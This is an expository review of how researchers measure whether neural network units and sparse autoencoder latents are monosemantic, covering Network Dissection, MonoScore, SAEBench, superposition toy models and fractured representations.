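Nobody has a full list of factors for ordinary photographs or text, so researchers cannot apply DCI and similar scores to them directly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the internal features of language models come without ground-truth labels, so tests that need labels cover only a small share of the concepts a model encodes. A partial list can also mislead, because a unit that responds to both dogs and rust looks perfectly modular if the list includes dogs but not rust.

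When no factors are known, researchers check whether a unit matches a concept from a large dictionary, whether the inputs that activate it resemble each other, whether a short description predicts when it activates, or whether changing it affects only one thing. They are looking for monosemantic units, which respond to one coherent concept, rather than polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated ones.

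### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier at the time, each unit computes an activation at many positions in the image, and these activations form a coarse map of where the unit responds.

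For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, marked the region above that level, and compared it with the region labelled with a concept. The score is the intersection over union, added up over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}.$$

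If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and the two regions share 50, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts with a detector.

The cut-off is low, since 11 shared pixels would be enough if the lamps covered 160 pixels. But a much higher cut-off would rule out common concepts, because the marked region is so small. Even a perfect detector for a colour that fills 10% of all pixels could score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

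Raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier trained here to recognise scenes, they found 194 of 256 units interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dictionary had few words for the simple patterns that units detect there. A unit that detects a concept missing from the dictionary will score badly even if its meaning is clear.

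### What rotation does to the units

Bau and colleagues also used rotation, which mixes units without losing information, to test whether single units are worth naming. If most directions were as interpretable as the units, a random rotation should leave about as many concept detectors as before.

A random rotation of the 256 units made each new unit a blend of all the old ones, with weights of around 1/16. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell less with smaller rotations. The network's accuracy need not change, because the next layer can begin by undoing the rotation.

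Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated layer without this help. They retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier and got 51.7% accuracy with rotation and 51.9% without. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

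So training favours the units' own axes in these networks, which is consistent with what Olah and colleagues saw when they compared units with random directions. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, so interpretability has to be measured separately. The result doesn't show that units are the best directions, because a random rotation tests only random alternatives. A search for good directions may find some that are easier to name than any unit.

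Zhou and colleagues also found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet barely changed its accuracy but seemed to reduce the number of detectors significantly. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. This result is relevant to activation rewards, which may use batch normalisation to prevent the network from increasing its reward by enlarging its weights.

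### MonoScore

The most popular way to search for better directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a strength called a latent. An encoder computes the latents, and a decoder stores the directions. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping most latents at zero. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand, and they may correspond to concepts that no dataset has labels for.

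*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for single units or latents that needs no labels, now often called MonoScore. A separate network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a vector. The cosine of the angle between the vectors of pictures $n$ and $m$, written $s_{nm}$, measures how similar the two pictures are. MonoScore is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the unit.

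Before weighting, min-max normalisation rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}, \qquad \mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This is the formula in *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which turns the score into a training objective. The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs, although their text describes a weighted average. With that divisor, a latent that fires for one picture in a hundred could score at most about 0.0001. Some of their reported scores reach 1, so they can't have used the printed formula to compute them.

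Suppose a unit's activations are 1 for each of two photographs of parrots, 0.5 for a ruler and 0 for a beach. The activations already run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the similarity is 0.9 between the two parrots and 0.2 between either parrot and the ruler.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot and parrot | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First parrot and ruler | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
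| Second parrot and ruler | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Any pair with the beach | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 2 | | 1.1 |

The MonoScore is 1.1/2 = 0.55. If the third picture were another equally similar parrot, it would be 0.9.

The absolute size of the activations doesn't affect MonoScore. If all four are multiplied by 100, the normalisation turns them back into 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding 10 to each has no effect either, so a unit with activations of 11, 11, 10.5 and 10 also scores 0.55, even though it responds strongly to the beach. An activation reward therefore can't raise MonoScore just by increasing weights or biases, which is useful. But MonoScore also can't show whether a unit has become more active, or whether it is ever inactive.

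Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. In each layer they tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. In SAEs with no more latents than the layer had units, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the SAE's design. With 64 times as many latents, the best one scored 1.00. But the best of so many latents can score high even if most do not. Scores across all latents generally rose only until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, then fell.

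MonoScore was compared with human judgement on 1,000 questions. In each, people saw the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched MonoScore in 79% of the questions. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The score also depends on the image encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between two pictures was 0.52 with CLIP as the encoder but 0.07 with DINOv3, which was trained on pictures alone. A latent that fired for pictures at random would score close to these averages, so a MonoScore of 0.5 might be no better than chance with CLIP but well above chance with DINOv3.

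Their alternative needs no outside encoder. It treats each picture as the set of latents that it activates. To score a latent, it takes all the pictures that activate it and averages the overlap between each pair of sets. If one bird picture activates latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates latents for wings, beaks and sky, they share two latents out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. With DINOv3, the correlation between this score and MonoScore was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. The drawback is that the score measures an SAE's latents using that same SAE's latents, so the overlaps become hard to interpret if many of them are polysemantic.

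### Testing explanations in words

Researchers often use one language model to label the latents of another. In the procedure Karvonen and colleagues describe, a language model is given passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. It is then given new passages and predicts which ones activate the latent using only that description, and its accuracy is the score.

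Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of the test:

- In simulation, the judge predicts the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, the judge picks out the passages that activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

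Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use detection or fuzzing instead. All three methods give high scores to descriptions that predict activations, but a latent that fires on a single common word is easy to predict and may reveal very little about the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that these scores often don't clearly distinguish one SAE design from another.

### Changing one feature and checking the others

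A good description of a latent doesn't show that the model uses it as described. *RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests this by intervening. In the SAEBench version, the experimenter runs the SAE on the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris to change the country, and puts the altered activations back into the model. If the latents isolate the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

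The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The final score is their average. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no method could get a perfect score. The experimenter may also copy several latents at once, so a high score doesn't mean that a single latent represents the country.

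Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, focus on the single latent that best predicts a labelled concept. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score is

$$\mathrm{FMS} = \text{accuracy} \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}.$$

The accuracy comes from a classifier that uses only this latent. The local term is high if removing the latent makes the concept hard to predict from the rest, and the global term is high if adding other latents barely improves the prediction. Suppose one latent gives an accuracy of 0.80 and further latents raise it by 0.07 on average. The global term is then 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. If the local term is 0.5, the two terms average 0.715, and the score is 0.80 × 0.715 = 0.57. A concept copied across ten latents would do badly on the local term, so the score is partly a test of compactness. It also requires labels. Fereidouni, Haider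 and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also use known concepts, but they measure how well a unit's activations separate one concept from another.

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench, which combines eight kinds of test, on more than 200 SAEs. Wider SAEs generally had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they were worse at isolating concepts. One possible cause is feature absorption. For example, a latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific latents fire on those words instead. Someone reading its description would not expect the gaps. The main exception to the decline with width was the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. It scored highest on five of the eight tests, although its reconstruction was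 less accurate than that of some other SAEs.

Two of those five tests now look unsound. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing the gender latents corrects it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that TPP scores fell during training when the test removed 50 or more latents. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, SCR at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

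Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, to see how much two single runs must differ before the difference reflects more than random variation.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent (113 datasets) | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
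| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a labelled concept from one or a few latents. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit. Even so, when Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Small improvements in a published SAE score may therefore be due to chance, especially if they come from a single training run.

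### Judging a unit by its strongest inputs

People usually name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which can make the unit seem much more selective than it is. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues sorted the pictures that activated each latent of an SAE by how strongly they activated it. One latent responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but it also responded weakly to sports and food. Another seemed to detect surgeons and operating rooms, but its weaker activations included shoes and soccer.

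They also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating pictures that belong to its most common class. In one SAE trained on CLIP, the average was 14% when every activating picture counted equally and 22% when stronger activations counted for more. The classes come from ImageNet, which separates many breeds of dog, so a latent that responds only to dogs would also score low. Still, a gallery of top pictures doesn't show this spread across classes.

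MonoScore includes weaker activations, which can dominate the score if there are enough of them. Suppose 10 polar bear pictures activate a latent at 1, 1,000 unrelated pictures activate it at 0.1, and the rest don't activate it. The pairs of polar bears have a total weight of 45, while all the other pairs have a total weight of 5,995. If the similarity is 0.9 between polar bears and 0.07 for every other pair, the MonoScore is 0.08, even though the ten strongest pictures all show polar bears. The people in Pach and colleagues' study saw only the top 16 pictures for each unit, so their agreement with MonoScore is little evidence about weaker activations.

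Network Dissection only partly avoids the problem of judging units by their strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues found a combination of units whose top-activating images consistently showed heads, but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than those images suggested. IoU covers many more positions than a gallery of top images, but it still ignores all activations below the top 0.5%. For a unit trained to activate strongly, it is safer to sample inputs from the whole range of activations.

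### Scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether automated explanation scores depend on the model having learned anything. They made versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers in place of the trained weights. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models, and used another language model to explain 100 latents from each SAE.

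For the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped. The test could still detect failure, since scores were close to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector. But a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent for that word and a judge can describe it accurately, even though the latent reflects the text and not anything the model learned.

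However, latents from random networks usually fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The gap in explanation scores was also larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that clearly separated trained from random networks, using one-layer transformers in one case and chess games in another. So the scores can be informative, but a high score needs to be compared with a random network's.

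In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In some SAEs they froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, and in others they let the decoder's directions move only a little from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored slightly lower than fully trained ones on automated explanation (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). RAVEL's overall score was among the most repeatable in Chanin's audit, yet here it didn't separate learned directions from largely random ones.

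Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the underlying features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

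However, the restricted SAEs were only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what explanation and probing scores measure. The decoder directions that could move a little had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That still allows a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one.

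## Why trained networks are hard to interpret

Many units in trained networks respond to things that seem unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

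A rotation can mix several features in each unit while the features stay perfectly separate as directions. Rotating the layer back would give each feature its own unit if this were the only problem. A network may also encode more features than it has units, assign two unrelated features to one unit by chance, or use features that each need several units. People may be unable to see some of the patterns it detects, and its internal organisation may be poor even when its output is perfect.

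### More features than units

Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to find out whether a layer can encode more features than it has units. The input $x$ is a list of made-up features. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

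$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction the network uses both to encode feature $i$ and to read it out. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenter marked as important.

With two units, the network encoded more of the five features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, it encoded only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it encoded four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it encoded all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

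An even smaller case, with two equally important features and a single unit, shows why. The network can use the unit for one feature and drop the other, or it can set $W = (1, -1)$, so that the first feature raises the activation and the second lowers it. If only the first feature is present, at 0.7, the activation is 0.7 and the readouts are 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are right. If the features are present together, at 0.7 and 0.5, they partly cancel. The activation is 0.2, and the network wrongly reconstructs the features as 0.2 and 0.

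Sharing the unit therefore causes error only when both features are present. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a given feature is present. With no bias, the average squared error from sharing is $p^2/3$. If the network drops one feature and always outputs its average value, the error is $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error from dropping one feature | Error from sharing the unit |
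|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing is about nine times better for rare features and four times worse for features that are always present. The break-even point is $p = 4/7$. Elhage and colleagues experimented with this case and found an abrupt switch between the two solutions as they varied sparsity and importance.

The ReLU is essential. Without it, the readout of −0.7 would count as an error. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

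$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference, which appears whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth. With a ReLU, negative overlaps are free as long as only one feature is present. Positive overlaps still do harm because, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains, they can produce spurious activations that corrupt the readout.

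The pentagon has both kinds. Neighbouring feature directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes this interference, but then a feature present at 0.3 reads as 0. Neither of the two units can be interpreted on its own either, because each changes with at least four of the five features.

The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger layers have room for far more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, if few enough features are active at once, a single layer can store exponentially many features and later layers can still read them easily.

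This makes superposition possible in language models but doesn't show how much of it they have. Elhage and colleagues consider it "very unclear" what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic units are only indirect evidence of superposition, because rotation also produces them. Some may not be polysemantic in the relevant sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a unit share a word. A unit that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than mixing two concepts.

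Stronger activations could not remove superposition, because doubling every activation also doubles the interference. The network would need more units or fewer features.

### Shared units by accident

Units can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trace this to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one unit will respond slightly more to dogs than the other units do, and training amplifies the difference. If there is also pressure to keep most activations at zero, that unit tends to become the only one that represents dogs. But the same unit may also have started with a slightly stronger response to aeroplanes than the others, in which case it can end up representing both.

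We can estimate how often this happens. With $m$ units, the chance that two given features start out strongest in the same unit is $1/m$. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

In the toy network that Lecomte and colleagues studied, about half of these collisions last. In the ones that last, one feature raises the activation and the other lowers it, so the ReLU at the output can separate the two, as in the one-unit example. With 256 features, the estimate is about 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and their experiments over this range agreed well with it. Accidental sharing becomes rarer only slowly as layers widen, and getting the expected number down to one would take more than 16,000 units.

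The toy network received only one feature at a time, so sharing a unit never caused errors. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, the shared unit would cause errors and training would favour separating them. Most unrelated features rarely appear together in real data, but perhaps not rarely enough for every accidentally shared unit to survive training. A penalty on total activation pushed this network's activations towards zero. Engineers often add such a penalty to make activations sparse and easier to read. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units can have the same effect.

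A plain activation reward would probably reinforce these accidents, because it favours whichever unit is already most active. However, a reward that made features compete for separate units could in principle remove these accidents.

### Changing which solution training finds

If some polysemanticity is accidental, it should be possible to avoid it without losing performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) did this in small networks. They generated 512 features, about eight of which were present in a typical input, and mixed them at random into 64 numbers. Each network was trained to recover all 512 features from these numbers, using a hidden layer of ReLU units.

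Because they had made the features themselves, they could test each unit on one feature at a time. A unit's score is its largest activation divided by the sum of its activations over all features:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)},$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of unit $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, at full strength. A unit that outputs 0.9 for one feature, 0.1 for another and 0 for the rest scores 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues counted a unit as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

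They then trained networks with 1,024 hidden units at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same main loss, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the remaining four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. In the networks with low learning rates, many units responded to a large share of the features.

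The monosemantic units had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a unit's output at zero until its input is strong enough, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At that value no unit activates and the network can't learn, so they let the biases drift slowly towards zero until units began to activate, and stopped the drift halfway through training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was as low as before or slightly lower.

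The price depended on the number of units:

| Hidden units (for 512 features) | Loss with negative starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly worse |
| More than 512 | Slightly better |

Some polysemantic units always remained. Networks with 64 inputs kept about 65 of them, which together made a rough overall estimate that the other units refined. When a typical input vector contained around 128 features, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic units were left. On a harder task, which required absolute values, negative starting biases had to be combined with a slower drift or a higher learning rate.

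These results are a problem for activation rewards. The easiest way to raise total activation is to raise the biases, which moves a network away from its monosemantic solutions. Jermyn and colleagues got similar monosemanticity by penalising activation, though a strong penalty hurt performance. Both of their successful methods work by keeping units at zero most of the time. A reward might still have the same effect if it favoured large activations on a few inputs and penalised activity on the rest.

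### Features that need more than one direction

So far each feature has had one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features in language models that need at least two dimensions. The clearest example is the day of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days lie in order around a circle in activation space. If Monday is day 0, one can write the position of day $\alpha$ as

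$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A unit that encoded only the first coordinate would respond most strongly to Monday, and equally to Tuesday and Sunday. It would look like a slightly imprecise Monday detector, and nobody who inspected only this unit would discover the circle.

A model might use two dimensions to store two separate features, such as a city's latitude and longitude, rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however one rotates it, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

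To find irreducible features, researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the model's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circular representation doesn't guarantee that a model can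 compute with it.

In Mistral 7B, the points between the days on the circle are also meaningful. For example, "very late on Monday" lands closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether more exist. A circle also fits within a plane, so a linear readout of two directions still works. The finding contradicts the idea that every feature has one direction, but not the broader idea that features occupy simple subspaces.

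If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, stronger activations cannot put that circle into one unit, because scaling up one coordinate only stretches it into an ellipse. Seven units, one for each day, would be easy to label but would no longer encode which days are neighbours.

### Dictionaries that change

SAEs are supposed to recover features that units mix together, but the list of features they produce is not fixed. Representing a day on the circle with two coordinates requires two active latents, while a latent that points straight at the day requires only one. Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE will therefore cover the circle with many similar latents. The training objective does not determine where on the circle these latents should sit, so two training runs may well place them differently, and a larger SAE can divide the circle more finely.

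Ordinary features that often appear together cause a similar problem. Imagine 100 pictures, of which 80 show a red triangle, 10 show something else that is red and 10 show a triangle in another colour. An SAE with one latent for red and one for triangles uses 180 activations in total. Adding a latent for red triangles reduces this to 100. The objective rewards sparsity, so it favours the third latent, although red and triangular are the only two properties that vary. Researchers call this splitting. If the SAE has room for only one latent, it does best with a direction somewhere between red and triangular, which represents neither cleanly, a problem known as hedging.

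*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that both come from the need to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping few latents active, and that both can occur even in small SAEs. They depend on how often features appear together, not on whether the features are correlated. Two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs appear together in 81% of them, so training favours merging them even though neither predicts the other.

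Reconstruction error can't identify the right dictionary either, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

There may not be a single right dictionary. A language model could give each country its own direction and also arrange those directions by wealth, climate and population. Some later units might respond to "Norway" and others to "cold". A dictionary of countries would make only the first group of units easy to understand, and a dictionary of attributes only the second.

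Stronger activations would not determine which dictionary to use, but a reward that gave every feature its own unit could in principle make a dictionary unnecessary.

### Patterns people cannot see

A unit might respond to exactly one thing, yet people might be unable to name that thing. Ilyas and colleagues tested for such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They made changes to pictures that people could hardly notice but that caused a classifier to mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures, using the classifier's wrong answers as labels. The training set looked mislabelled to people, but the new network classified ordinary pictures far better than chance.

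The altered pictures must therefore have contained patterns that people don't see but that also distinguish real cats from real dogs. A unit for such a pattern could score perfectly on modularity if the pattern were on the list of factors, but it would still fail the interpretability test because a person could not understand it. Stronger activations could not help, since responding more strongly to an invisible pattern does not make a unit easier to name.

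Superposition may explain part of this. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the direction for "cat" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 would be hard to notice, but together they would raise the readout for "cat" by 0.5. On this account, some invisible patterns are faint mixtures of many ordinary features. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also connects the two. But the network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues learned from scratch, so it would have learned nothing about real cats from interference peculiar to the original classifier, unless networks trained on similar pictures arrange their features in similar ways.

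### Fractured representations

The explanations above take the training method for granted. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that the method itself produces badly organised networks, with what they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, such as one for counting apples and another for counting bricks. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept. This roughly corresponds to being both compact and modular, but Kumar and colleagues apply it to the whole network, including its weights.

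Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour. Since the only possible inputs are the pixel positions, one can show a unit's activation at every pixel as an image. This image is a complete record of the unit's behaviour, unlike a gallery of the images that activate a unit most.

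In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. Its drawing was practically identical, but its units showed irregular patches, and symmetry seemed to appear only in the final output, after 12 layers.

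Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the drawing changed. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They selected the examples they printed but released the full set.

The trained network may have clean features along directions other than its units. Kumar and colleagues argue against this possibility. They say that the network's patterns look nothing like parts of a skull, and that their results held when they looked along the main directions of variation instead of at single units. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and only the Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways. This is good evidence that the trained network is fragile, but weaker evidence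 that it contains no readable directions.

The skull's implications for large models are less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have developed one general method for adding things up, or may just have seen enough examples to cover the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Its behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

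The comparison has other limits. The trained network was fitted to a single picture, so its training did little to favour learning that skulls in general are symmetric. With thousands of skulls, one shared mechanism might be the easier solution, and Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this. The Picbreeder network also grew from a simpler one over many generations, guided by people who like symmetry. Any of these differences could matter, but Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger and more complicated networks when given a fixed target picture instead of human choices. This suggests that aiming directly at a target is part of the problem.

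In the toy networks, sharing units was the best solution when features were rare and units were scarce. This suggests that fracture is not the only cause of superposition and polysemanticity, though Kumar and colleagues think both are probably consequences of it.

Two of the same researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since tried to improve gradient descent. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) adds an auxiliary loss. In one version, a second network compresses each unit's activations over many inputs into two numbers, then reconstructs the activations from those numbers. The auxiliary loss is the reconstruction error, so it favours units with simple, regular patterns. Each unit's activations are first rescaled to the same average and spread, so the main network can't reduce the auxiliary loss just by making its activations smaller.

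On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced units that were visibly more symmetric. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Sheppard and colleagues also trained small networks built like language models on division modulo 97, a task on which networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The table shows the median number of training steps before a network solved at least 99% of the new problems. All these networks also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

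| Extra objective | Applied to hidden units | Applied to attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Regular pattern for each unit or attention weight | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| Regular pattern across a whole layer | 31,000 | 13,000 |
| Across a whole layer, with a random, untrained second network | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The speed-up is large, but in the whole-layer version much of it also appeared when the second network was random. Some of the benefit may therefore come from forcing the activations into few dimensions, whether or not the second network has learned what regular patterns look like. Faster learning also doesn't show that people could name the units.

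Stronger activations could not fix a fractured representation. If a network uses separate mechanisms for the two halves of a skull, they remain separate when both fire more strongly.

### Whether larger networks are easier to read

Larger networks have more room, so one might hope that their units are cleaner. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict how a unit will respond. Participants see pictures that activate the unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. This is more demanding than judging whether a gallery looks coherent, because participants have to apply their idea of what activates the unit to pictures outside the gallery.

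*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared a range of image models using an established test of how well people understand single units. Units were not made easier to understand by larger models, larger datasets, or a different architecture or training scheme. The study did not include the largest vision model of its time, and image models have changed since.

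This does not necessarily conflict with the toy networks, in which wider layers had more monosemantic units. Jermyn and colleagues kept the number of features at 512 while they added units, but a larger image model can also learn more features, so it may have just as many features per unit. The human study also tested units rather than directions, and it explicitly assumes that features line up with units. If larger models spread their features across many units, their features could become clearer even if their units do not.

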